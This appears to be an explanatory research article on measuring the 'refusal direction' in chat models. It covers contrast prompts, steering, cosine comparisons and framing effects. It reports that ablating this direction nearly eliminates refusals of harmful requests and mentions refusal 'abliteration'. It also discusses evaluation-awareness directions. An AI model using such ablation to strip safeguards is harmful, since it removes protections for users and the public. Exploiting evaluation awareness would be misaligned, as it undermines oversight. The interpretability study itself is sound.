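# How contrastive prompts and extraction methods change the measured refusal direction in language models

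## What is a refusal direction and how is it measured?

A refusal direction is a vector in a language model's activation space along which requests the model refuses differ from requests it answers. Researchers obtain one by running the model on two sets of prompts, usually harmful and harmless requests, and comparing the activations. They use it to study how a chat model comes to refuse a request.

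The idea of a refusal direction comes from interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained neural network do. Developers fine-tune chat models to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones, but this training does not specify the internal mechanism that produces refusals. A model might have many separate mechanisms for different kinds of harmful request, such as those involving weapons, fraud or slurs, or all these requests might affect a common internal quantity. In 2024, a group of researchers reported evidence that there is a common quantity and that it is a single direction. Much later work on refusal uses their method, usually with a few changes.

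### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes an activation, which is a vector of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3 8B, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters, that vector has 4,096 entries, so we can treat an activation as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass their activations through a sequence of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process using a residual stream, a running activation for each token that every layer reads from and adds its result to. At any point, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token before any layer has acted) and everything earlier layers have added.

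What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a signal from layer 10 may still be readable at layer 20. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any single entry of an activation to mean something on its own. It is more natural to look for refusal as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of all the entries.

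The token position where activations are read also matters, because in these models an activation can depend only on its own token and the tokens before it. The activation at the first word of a request therefore can't reflect what the rest of the request asks, but one at the end of the prompt can.

In a chat model's input, though, other tokens usually follow the user's own words. *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, and that a chat template converts the conversation into such a sequence by inserting control tokens that show who is speaking. The template typically adds a marker right after the request to close the user's turn, then a few tokens to open the assistant's turn. The details vary by model, and some templates add nothing to open the assistant's turn.

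These trailing template tokens are a convenient place to measure activations because they are the same for every prompt. If the activation at the closing marker differs between two prompts, the difference must come from the text before it, whether from its content, its wording, or perhaps only its length.

### The 2024 recipe

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., NeurIPS 2024) sets out the method that later work starts from.

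They began with a contrast set, two groups of prompts whose activations they would compare. For the harmful group, they sampled 128 requests from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, three public collections of requests that a chat model is supposed to refuse. For the harmless group, they sampled 128 everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection. They set aside another 32 prompts per group for validation, taking the harmful ones from a different collection, HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca again.

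Next they put every training prompt into the model's chat template, ran the model on it, and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the request (they call these the post-instruction tokens). Write $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ for the activation at token position $i$ and layer $l$ when the model reads prompt $t$. Each group has a mean activation at each position and layer:

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

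The candidate direction is one mean minus the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

This formula is the difference-in-means estimator, where an estimator is any formula or training procedure that turns the activations of a contrast set into a direction. The main alternative is a probe, a linear classifier trained to tell the groups apart. Subtracting the means cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as the fact that both consist of instructions to a chatbot, but keeps any average difference between them, whether or not it has anything to do with refusal. If the harmful prompts happen to be blunter or shorter than the harmless ones, any effect of bluntness or brevity on the activations goes into $r$ as well.

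The vector's length is the distance between the two group means. When only the direction matters, researchers rescale the vector to length 1 and write it as $\hat r$.

Each combination of layer and post-instruction token gives one candidate direction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by intervening on the model and observing how its behaviour changed.

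### Steering and ablation

They used two interventions. Steering adds the vector to the activations:

$$x \leftarrow x + r$$

Arditi and colleagues did this only at the layer from which the candidate came, but at every token position. Ablation removes the component of the activations that lies along the direction:

$$x \leftarrow x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

Here $\hat r^{\top} x$ is a number that measures how far the activation $x$ extends along $\hat r$. Multiplying it by $\hat r$ gives a vector, and subtracting that vector from $x$ leaves an activation perpendicular to $\hat r$. They ablated the direction at every layer and token position because a later layer could otherwise add the component back to the residual stream.

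In a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmful prompts have mean activation $(5, 1)$ and the harmless ones $(2, 1)$. Then $r = (3, 0)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$. Steering moves a harmless prompt's activation from $(2, 4)$ to $(5, 4)$, so its first coordinate matches the harmful mean. Ablation removes the whole component along $\hat r$, which moves $(5, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$. The first coordinate is now 0, not the harmless mean of 2, so ablation could in principle disturb harmless requests too, and experimenters have to check for this.

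Ablation tests whether refusal depends on the direction, which it does if the model stops refusing once the direction is removed. Steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to make the model refuse, and a positive result shows this only for the strength tested.

### Choosing one candidate

Arditi and colleagues scored all the candidates on the validation prompts. A given model's refusals tend to open with the same few tokens (for some models, just "I"), so they used the probability $P$ that the model's reply starts with one of these tokens as a proxy for refusal. This was faster than generating full replies for every candidate. They expressed $P$ as log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is above zero when $P$ is above one half.

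They then took the candidate whose ablation lowered this score most on the 32 harmful prompts, subject to three conditions:

- Steering with the candidate had to bring the average score on the 32 harmless prompts above zero.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They required a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) below 0.1.
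- It had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may do no more than raise the probability of particular words, and they wanted something more general than a ban on the word "I".

For Llama-3 8B, the selected refusal direction came from layer 12 of 32, at the token that ends the user's turn. In most of the other models, it came from the last token of the chat template.

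The subtraction produces candidate directions from activations alone. The selection stage then picks the candidate that best controls refusal on 64 validation prompts, so the result also depends on the model's behaviour. This candidate may not be the one that separates the two groups most cleanly, and others may have performed almost as well.

### What the paper found

Arditi and colleagues ran the procedure on 13 openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), the largest with 72 billion parameters. They tested each chosen direction on new prompts: 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, such as an apology.

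Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablating the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal score on harmful requests fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Steering with the direction made models refuse harmless instructions that they had previously answered. The paper concludes from these two results that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal in these models.

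The drop in refusals would be hard to explain if refusal consisted of many unrelated reactions, because removing one direction out of several thousand should then have left most of them in place. Counting refusal phrases is imprecise, since a garbled reply without an apology counts as a non-refusal, but the drop is too large and appears in too many models for occasional miscounting to explain it.

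The result does not establish that the chosen direction is the only one that would work, or that a different 128 prompts per group would have led to the same one. Arditi and colleagues describe their extraction method as reliant on heuristics and probably not optimal, and they offer the paper as a proof that such a direction exists. The single-direction conclusion is best read as provisional, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) disputes it.

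### How to compare two directions

Suppose two researchers each extract a refusal direction from the same model. The usual measure of their agreement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. Its square is often easier to interpret, because it gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. For example, a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and a share of one quarter, not one half.

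A cosine similarity between two directions should be reported with its chance level, which is close to zero in high dimensions. *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* (2023) explains that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. If one vector points to the pole, a second vector picked at random will almost certainly point near the equator, making it almost perpendicular to the first.

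The size of the typical deviation follows from a short argument. Let $v$ be a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and turn the axes so that the other vector lies along the first one. The cosine is then just $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average of $v_1^2$ is $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average cosine is zero and its typical size is

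$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ that is $1/64$, or about 0.016.

This figure assumes that every direction is equally likely, but real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (2023) studies the mean and variance of the cosine between independent vectors from a distribution with any mean and any covariance matrix $\Sigma$. When the mean is zero and the variance isn't concentrated in just a few directions, the typical size of the cosine is roughly $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}\,/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, which reduces to $1/\sqrt d$ if all directions vary equally. If the activations varied mainly within 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.1. So 0.016 is a lower bound, and the chance level for vectors from an actual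 model is probably some way above it.

Two refusal directions can be more similar than chance would predict and still differ greatly. A cosine of 0.3 between them would be around 19 times the 0.016 expected by chance, too large to be luck if directions were spread evenly through the space. But 91 per cent of each vector's squared length would still come from the component perpendicular to the other.

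### What the recipe leaves open

Measuring a refusal direction requires choosing a contrast set, a framing, a layer, a token position and an estimator. The framing is the text placed around each request, such as a system message (a standing instruction to the model before the conversation starts). Researchers who build on the work of Arditi and colleagues, or who only use the same name for what they measure, have made different choices from theirs.

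*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows the 2024 method but adds a system message before every request and chooses three layers in advance by their depth in the network, instead of using validation prompts to pick one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also cites the 2024 paper as the basis for its method, but it compares prompts that were refused with prompts that were not. Both groups come from the BeaverTails dataset, so a prompt's label depends on whether it was refused instead of where it came from. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) departs further from the 2024 method by comparing responses that a judge marked as refusals with other valid responses.

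| Recipe | First group | Second group | Token read | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 128 harmful requests | 128 harmless requests | Best template token on validation prompts | Best layer on validation prompts |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | 450 harmful requests | 450 harmless requests | Last token | Three, at 36, 62.5 and 75 per cent of depth |
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | Refused prompts | Non-refused prompts | Last in Qwen3-8B, fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B | A direction at every layer |
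| *Constitutional Value Potentials* | Responses marked as refusals | Up to 4,000 other valid responses | Several positions | A direction at every layer |

All four use difference-in-means, so the table understates the variety. The choice of contrast also affects which models can be measured. A contrast based on the harmfulness of the request is available for any model, but one based on the model's behavior requires examples of the model refusing. *Constitutional Value Potentials* reports no direction for a Mistral model because the judge marked only five of its 15,160 responses as refusals.

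The number of prompts seems to matter much less than their kind. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* repeated a steering experiment on a Gemma model with up to 128 prompts per category instead of 32. Across 11 categories of refused request, no measure of the steering effect changed by more than 0.04. This suggests that 32 prompts of a given kind are enough to average out most of the noise. However, the experiment compared the effects of adding the directions, and two vectors can have similar effects while pointing in different directions.

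Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, mainly studies evaluation awareness, a model's internal sense that someone is testing it. Researchers extract a direction for it the same way they do for refusal, and he notes that in both cases the method requires a certain type of prompt but leaves the choice of prompts open. In his experiments, changing the test items barely moved the direction, while changing the text around them moved it a long way.

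Calling a refusal direction "robust" can mean two things. The first is that the direction is reproducible, so a second researcher using other prompts, another framing or another estimator would recover roughly the same vector. Cosine similarity can test this, provided the researcher says what varied between the two extractions and what stayed fixed. The second is that the direction actually represents refusal. A vector could be identical in every extraction and still track something that merely accompanies refusal in the contrast set. The most obvious candidate is the harmfulness of the request, for which *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a separate direction. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their own vector might represent harm or danger, or nothing that can be described simply.

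Steering and ablation can't show by themselves whether a direction represents refusal or danger. If a model refuses a request because it first represents the request as dangerous, adding a "danger" direction will produce refusals and removing it will prevent them, just as with a refusal direction. To distinguish the two, researchers need requests where only one is present, such as harmless requests that the model refuses anyway.

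## How do the two sets of prompts shape the direction?

Difference-in-means keeps every average difference between the two groups of prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the vector contains besides refusal. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* compares requests from AdvBench with instructions from Alpaca. The AdvBench requests are harmful, but they also tend to cover different subjects from the Alpaca instructions. Their phrasing differs as well, because different people wrote them for a different purpose.

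### A worked example

Suppose a model represents refusal, harm and topic along three perpendicular directions, with unit vectors $e_R$, $e_H$ and $e_T$. Suppose also that the average activations of the two groups differ by 2 units along refusal, 2 along harm and 1 along topic. Then

$$r = 2e_R + 2e_H + e_T, \qquad \lVert r\rVert = \sqrt{4+4+1} = 3, \qquad \cos(r, e_R) = \frac{2}{3}$$

A cosine of 2/3 corresponds to an angle of about 48 degrees, and refusal accounts for 4/9 of the vector's squared length. The vector's cosine with harm is also 2/3, so a researcher would have equal reason to call it a harm direction.

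Better-matched prompts remove some of the differences:

| Held fixed across the two groups | Difference in refusal, harm, topic | Length | Cosine with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Topic | 2, 2, 0 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Harm | 2, 0, 1 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| Harm and topic | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

Fixing the topic gains little here because topic was the smallest difference to begin with.

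Suppose a second researcher repeats the unmatched contrast with requests on other subjects, so that the topic component points along a new perpendicular direction. The two measured vectors have a cosine of about 0.89, although each has a cosine of only 0.67 with refusal. They are this similar partly because both contain the same harm component. Repeating a contrast with new prompts of the same kind can't reveal a confound that all such prompts share.

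The components in a real model may not be perpendicular. If the refusal and harm directions had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the unmatched vector's cosine with refusal would be 0.83 instead of 0.67. However, the harmfulness direction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* seems to act differently from the refusal direction. In a task that adds a question to the prompt, such as whether the request could cause harm, steering along the two directions had opposite effects on the model's behaviour.

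### Crossing harm with refusal

If harm and refusal always occur together, no contrast can separate them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sort prompts by whether the model should refuse them and whether it does. This gives four cells:

- Harmful-refused (HR): the model should refuse the prompt and does.
- Harmful-complied (HC): the model should refuse but answers.
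- Benign-refused (BR): the prompt is harmless but the model refuses it, which is over-refusal.
- Benign-complied (BC): the prompt is harmless and the model answers it.

There are six ways to pair the cells, and each pairing leaves something uncontrolled.

| Pairing | What it isolates | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| HR − BC | Refusal and harm together | Topic, wording, source of the prompts |
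| HR − HC | Refusal of harmful requests | How serious or obvious the harm is |
| BR − BC | Refusal of harmless requests | Alarming words, sensitive subjects |
| HR − BR | Harm, among refused requests | The reason for refusing |
| HC − BC | Harm, among answered requests | Whether the model recognised the harm |
| HC − BR | Harm minus refusal | Severity, wording, the reason for refusing |

Arditi and colleagues' 2024 method is close to HR − BC because their models refused nearly all the harmful requests. In the worked example, this pairing would give refusal and harm equal weight.

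HR − HC and BR − BC each keep the annotator's harm label the same on both sides of the contrast, but the model's own behaviour decides which side a prompt falls on. The model may answer a harmful request because its internal estimate of harm is too low, or refuse a harmless one because that estimate is too high. The two sides can therefore differ a lot in estimated harm, and that difference ends up in the direction.

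The design allows a check on whether refusal and harm simply add up. If they did, and nothing else differed between the cells, HR − HC and BR − BC would both equal the refusal component, so their cosine would be 1.

### Directions from different cells

Joad and colleagues measured these cosines in Google's chat model Gemma-2 9B, at layer 20 and the template token just before the reply. They compared directions from a large training collection with several reference directions. They averaged 11,872 harmful-refused (HR) and 8,048 benign-complied (BC) prompts from that collection for the HR − BC reference. They built other references from 161 HR, 194 BC and 32 HC prompts in XSTest, a separate test of exaggerated caution.

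| Reference direction | HR − BC | BR − BC | HR − HC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR − BC, training collection | 0.92 | 0.10 | Not reported |
| HR − HC, training collection | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| HR − BC, XSTest | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| HR − HC, XSTest | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

The cosine between the two contrasts that should isolate refusal is 0.28 using the training reference and 0.24 using the XSTest one. Sampling noise explains only a little of the gap between these values and 1. When Joad and colleagues split the data and estimated each direction twice, the two estimates had a cosine of 0.86 for HR − HC and 0.77 for BR − BC. Noise multiplies the cosine between two directions by roughly the square root of the product of these figures, so if both contrasts measured the same direction, their cosine should be about 0.81.

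The table also bears on how much of the standard direction is refusal. The group means satisfy an exact identity:

$$\text{HR} - \text{BC} = (\text{HR} - \text{BR}) + (\text{BR} - \text{BC})$$

The last term is the effect of refusal among harmless prompts, and its cosine with the whole is only about 0.10. Unless that term is much longer than the whole, it contributes around a tenth of the vector's length. The rest comes from HR − BR, where both groups are refused and only the harm is supposed to differ. But the same vector also splits another way:

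$$\text{HR} - \text{BC} = (\text{HR} - \text{HC}) + (\text{HC} - \text{BC})$$

Here the refusal term has a cosine of 0.47 with the standard direction, so it contributes nearly half of that direction if the two are about equally long. Refusal's share therefore depends on whether one measures refusal among harmless or harmful prompts, and there may be no single correct figure.

Joad and colleagues conclude that the HR − BC direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and is not a generic refusal axis. The results for this model and layer support that conclusion. They are weaker evidence about what the BR − BC direction represents, because the model can refuse harmless prompts for unrelated reasons, perhaps an alarming word in one and a missing attachment in another. BR − BC directions from the training collection had a cosine of only 0.15 with a BR − BC reference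 from XSTest, while HR − BC directions reached 0.53 with the same reference. That reference was based on 23 refused prompts, but a cosine of 0.53 is too high for it to be pure noise.

### A new sample and a new source

The same experiments help distinguish the effect of having too few contrast prompts from that of having the wrong kind. Joad and colleagues drew 100 small samples from the training collection, each with 32 HR and 32 BC prompts, and computed a direction from each. The mean cosine with the large HR − BC reference was 0.96, with a range from 0.90 to 0.98, according to the paper's text (its table gives the 0.92 cited above). With either figure, the small samples produce directions similar to the reference, not just similar steering effects.

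When they replaced the large reference with one built from a single random sample of 32 prompts per group, the mean cosine was 0.90, about what noise in both vectors would produce. It was 0.84 with a reference built from 32 hand-picked prompts per group, drawn from four combined sources, and 0.70 with the XSTest reference, although that reference used several times as many prompts. Changing where the prompts came from lowered the mean cosine more than cutting their number from thousands to 32.

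Within a single category of refusal, directions from different small samples agreed even more closely, with average cosines ranging from 0.96 to 0.99 across the categories. Some of these figures are probably inflated because the samples overlap. SorryBench, one of the prompt collections used, has only 50 hate-speech prompts, so any two samples of 32 must share at least 14.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

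Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A request may need an ability the model lacks, leave out essential information, or treat the model as a person with a body and a past. Joad and colleagues built a separate direction for each of 11 categories, taking 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones each time. The prompts came from four public collections:

- SorryBench supplied hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give.
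- CoCoNot supplied safety concerns and four kinds of request that are not about safety: humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported.
- WildGuardMix supplied a general safety category.
- XSTest supplied a category labelled over-refusal, although the paper's appendix takes the refused side from that collection's 200 unsafe prompts, which would make it another safety category.

According to the paper, the typical cosine between two of these directions in Gemma-2 9B was 0.4 to 0.6. But only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The highest is 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest is −0.06, between the XSTest category and incomplete requests. The average is about 0.55, so one direction typically accounts for around 30 per cent of another's squared length.

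A clustering algorithm divided the 11 directions into a group of seven that concern safety or content policy and a group of four that concern ability or missing information. The average cosine similarity is about 0.71 within the first group, 0.64 within the second group and 0.42 between the two. Repeated samples from one category agree too closely for noise to explain this difference. All 11 directions still increase refusals when researchers steer with them.

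A contrast set restricted to one kind of refusal gives a direction for that kind. If two researchers both followed the 2024 subtraction method, but one used incomplete requests and the other used the WildGuardMix safety prompts, their refusal directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.13.

The direction also depends on the benign prompts. Ten of the 11 categories share one benign pool, taken from WildGuardMix, and XSTest has its own. Sharing a pool makes the categories easier to compare because the subtracted mean stays roughly the same, but it also adds any peculiarity of that pool to all ten directions. In nine of the ten, the refused prompts come from another collection, so the direction also contains differences between that collection and WildGuardMix.

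The cosines show signs of this. Two of the seven safety directions, those for WildGuardMix and XSTest, each use refused and benign prompts from a single collection, and their cosines with the four non-safety directions run from −0.06 to 0.31. The other five compare one collection with another, as the non-safety directions do, and their cosines with those four run from 0.33 to 0.72. The refused prompts in the five may have more in common with the non-safety requests, but a shared "not from WildGuardMix" component would produce the same pattern. If there is such a component, the different kinds of refusal are less similar than the average cosines suggest.

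Joad and colleagues argue that the clusters don't follow the collections, since the CoCoNot safety category joins the other safety categories. This shows that the collection isn't the main influence, but it could still have some, since the CoCoNot safety direction has a higher cosine with the direction for CoCoNot's indeterminate requests (0.72) than with the WildGuardMix safety direction (0.66).

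### Topic or reason for refusing?

Categories of refusal also differ in subject matter. Requests for help with crimes mention crime, and requests the model can't carry out often mention images or audio. The 11 directions might therefore differ because of what the prompts are about rather than why the model declines them. Joad and colleagues looked at this in two ways.

They first had a language model label the subject of every refused prompt, without telling it the prompt's category or collection. The labels reduced to 18 domains. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12 per cent of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health appeared in ten each. They conclude that domain alone can't explain the geometry.

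This rules out the extreme case in which each category has a topic to itself. It leaves room for a smaller effect, because a mean depends on proportions. If a fraction $p_k$ of the refused prompts and a fraction $q_k$ of the benign prompts concern topic $k$, and $t_k$ is that topic's average effect on the activation, then topic adds

$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,t_k$$

to the direction. The sum is sure to vanish only when the proportions match. Two categories can both include some health prompts and still differ in topic if health makes up 5 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other. The labels also covered only the refused prompts, so they give no $q_k$ for the benign pool.

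The other test was an experiment in which Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 32 refused prompts used to build a direction, keeping each prompt's subject but changing the kind of refusal it was likely to get. They built a new direction from the rewritten prompts and the same pool of benign prompts, used it to steer Gemma-2 9B on 50 harmful prompts, and sorted the refusals by the reason given. If the directions captured only the prompts' topics, the rewriting should have made no difference.

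| Rewriting | Reason counted | Refusals giving it, unsteered | Refusals giving it, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to capability | Capability | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Safety to missing information | Missing information | 14 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Safety to unsupported format | Capability | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Missing information to safety | Safety | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Capability to safety | Safety | 26 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
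| Unsupported format to safety | Safety | 26 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The only large change was for safety prompts rewritten as capability requests. When asked about the procedures for human taxidermy, the unsteered model replied that this was illegal, while the steered model replied that as an AI it could not perform actions in the real world. In two of the six cases, little changed. Joad and colleagues suggest that a model will keep giving a safety reason for refusing a plainly harmful request however the rewriter phrases it.

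They take the two tests together to mean that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The table alone doesn't support a claim that strong, because three of the four successes are shifts of four to seven replies out of 50. But the table may understate those three shifts, because it compares steering along the rebuilt direction with no steering at all, when the natural comparison is with steering along the original direction. In a separate test, steering along two of the original non-safety directions made Gemma give capability reasons in all of its refusals. Against that baseline, about 30 safety refusals out of 50 would be a big change. The cosine between each original direction and its rebuilt version would have answered the question about geometry more directly.

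### Matched quadruples

Matching prompts from the start avoids some of these difficulties. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and nearly the same wording. Each set contains a request the model lacks the knowledge to answer, a request it should decline for safety reasons, and an answerable control for each of these two requests.

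In one example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number. The knowledge-refusal prompt asks about a character from a novel, and the safety-refusal prompt asks about a named person living in the user's building. The controls ask about the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

Son and colleagues used a language model to generate 600 candidate pairs across 20 topic categories, then filtered them with fixed rules and a second model. They wrote controls that kept the original's opening and at least half of the combined vocabulary. They kept only sets in which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. The models were Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B, each in its original form and after extra training on both kinds of refusal.

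The direction for each kind of refusal is the average difference in activation between each refused prompt and its own control, measured at the last token of the prompt. The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model, at the layer where they were most similar. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, fell in the same range. A separate set of 125 matched examples based on XSTest gave 0.76 in Qwen3.5.

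Son and colleagues also divide each direction into a shared part and a type-specific part. They rescale both directions to length 1, take the direction halfway between them as the common one, and measure how much of each lies along it. The results follow from the cosine $c$ by arithmetic:

$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

This gives 0.92 to 0.95 for the shared part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the specific part, so the shared part makes up 85 to 90 per cent of each direction's squared length. These figures look more impressive than the cosines but contain the same information. Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71 on the shared part.

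However, probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls classified 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge prompts correctly. A probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

Since all four prompts in a set follow one template, Son and colleagues checked whether the template could explain the similarity. They compared the activations of the two refused prompts with each other, and did the same for the two controls. They reasoned that if shared wording were the whole explanation, the controls should be at least as similar as the refusals. The controls were more similar at every layer in all six models (0.94 against 0.90 on average in the original Llama), and the paper concludes that templates don't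 explain the result. This conclusion seems backwards, because the template explanation predicts more similar controls. The design guards against template effects better than the check does, because subtracting each control from its own refused prompt cancels most of the wording they share, so the template is unlikely to affect the directions.

A subtler confound could remain after the subtraction. The instructions for writing controls favour public institutions and official processes for both kinds of refusal. In the phone number example, both subtractions compare an individual with an institution. Any general difference between asking about individuals and asking about institutions would enter both the knowledge direction and the safety direction, raising their cosine for reasons unrelated to refusal.

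Even so, the matched and unmatched results differ widely. The knowledge direction resembles BR − BC, because a knowledge refusal is also a refusal of a harmless request, though a justified one. The safety direction resembles HR − BC. In Gemma-2 9B, Joad and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.10 between BR − BC and HR − BC using unmatched prompts, while Son and colleagues found 0.71 between the knowledge and safety directions using matched prompts. Matching may explain some of this difference, because unmatched prompts add topic and wording components that point in different directions. But the matched study also reports the layer with the best agreement and keeps only clear-cut cases that every model handled as intended. Separating these effects would require measuring the same refusals with and without matched controls.

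### Pairing and topic matching

Pairing prompts does not by itself change a difference-in-means direction. For $n$ pairs with activations $a_i$ and $b_i$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i) = \bar a - \bar b$$

so shuffling the partners gives the same vector. What helps is that writing prompts in pairs forces the two groups to have the same mix of topics and phrasings. A researcher could get the same benefit by balancing the groups as wholes.

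Pairing can also reduce noise. Along any one axis, if the activations in both groups have variance $\sigma^2$ and paired prompts have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

If the activations for paired prompts have a correlation of 0.8, the estimated direction has a fifth of the variance it would have with unrelated prompts, so 32 pairs would be as precise as 160 unrelated prompts per group.

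However, matching also makes the true difference smaller. If the noise in an estimate has length $s$ and is perpendicular to a true difference of length $L$, the estimate's cosine with the true difference is $L/\sqrt{L^2+s^2}$. With $s = 1$, a true difference of length 3 gives a cosine of 0.95, and one of length 0.5 gives 0.45. A tightly matched contrast can therefore give a less accurate estimate than a loose one if the noise doesn't shrink along with the difference.

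Matching the two sets of prompts also removes differences that cause refusal, along with irrelevant ones, and adding more prompts won't solve this. Suppose a model is more likely to refuse any request about weapons, and a later layer combines a weapons feature with a harm feature to determine the reply. A contrast between harmful and harmless requests about weapons cancels the weapons feature because both sets contain it. The resulting vector gives us more information about what separates refusals from answers within that topic, but less about why the model refuses requests on that topic so often. Holding harm fixed causes a similar problem, because harm is the reason for most refusals.

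Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, reports that directions from topic-matched contrasts had almost no effect on refusal, while directions from unmatched contrasts had a large effect. This result comes from only one model, with two billion parameters, and ten test prompts. In contrast, when Son and colleagues steered their three retrained models with matched directions, refusals of the control prompts generally increased, by a large amount in Llama and a smaller amount in Gemma.

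## How does the wording around a request change the direction?

A researcher can put the same text around the requests in both groups of prompts, as *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* does with its system message. Or the researcher can use the same requests in both groups and change only the text around them from one group to the other.

Suppose a framing $f$ adds a fixed vector $w_f$ to the activation, whatever the request. If harmful requests have mean activation $\mu$ and harmless ones $\nu$, then using the same framing on both sides gives

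$$(\mu + w_f) - (\nu + w_f) = \mu - \nu$$

and putting two different framings around the same harmful requests gives

$$(\mu + w_f) - (\mu + w_g) = w_f - w_g$$

When harmful and harmless requests share the same framing, subtracting their activations cancels the framing's common effect. The framing can then change the direction only by changing how the model processes harmful requests relative to harmless ones. Wording should matter most when the same requests appear under two different framings, because the requests cancel and the direction consists entirely of the difference between the framings' effects.

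### Six framings crossed with six

Noël ran the most thorough test of that design, though he studied awareness of being evaluated, not refusal. He wrote six framings that present a prompt as part of an evaluation, for example by telling the model that an oversight team is watching the session, and six that present it as ordinary deployment, such as a private chat with a member of the public. Matching each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 pairs. For each pair, he placed the same task text in both framings and took the difference between the mean activations. He tested ten open-weight models from four families, the largest with seven billion parameters.

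Two directions computed from the same pair of framings, on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. These figures come from activations averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, many of which belong to the framings. When Noël used only the last token's activations, the cosine was still 0.98 for the same pair and 0.352 for different pairs, so the framings' share of the tokens doesn't seem to explain the difference.

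He also divided the variation among the directions into parts. Write $E_i$ for the mean activation under evaluation framing $i$ and $D_j$ for the mean under deployment framing $j$, with bars for averages over the six framings. Each direction is then

$$r_{ij} = E_i - D_j = (\bar E - \bar D) + (E_i - \bar E) - (D_j - \bar D)$$

The part common to all 36 directions accounts for 27.3 per cent of the variance, the part specific to the evaluation framing for 39.9 per cent, and the part specific to the deployment framing for 31.5 per cent.

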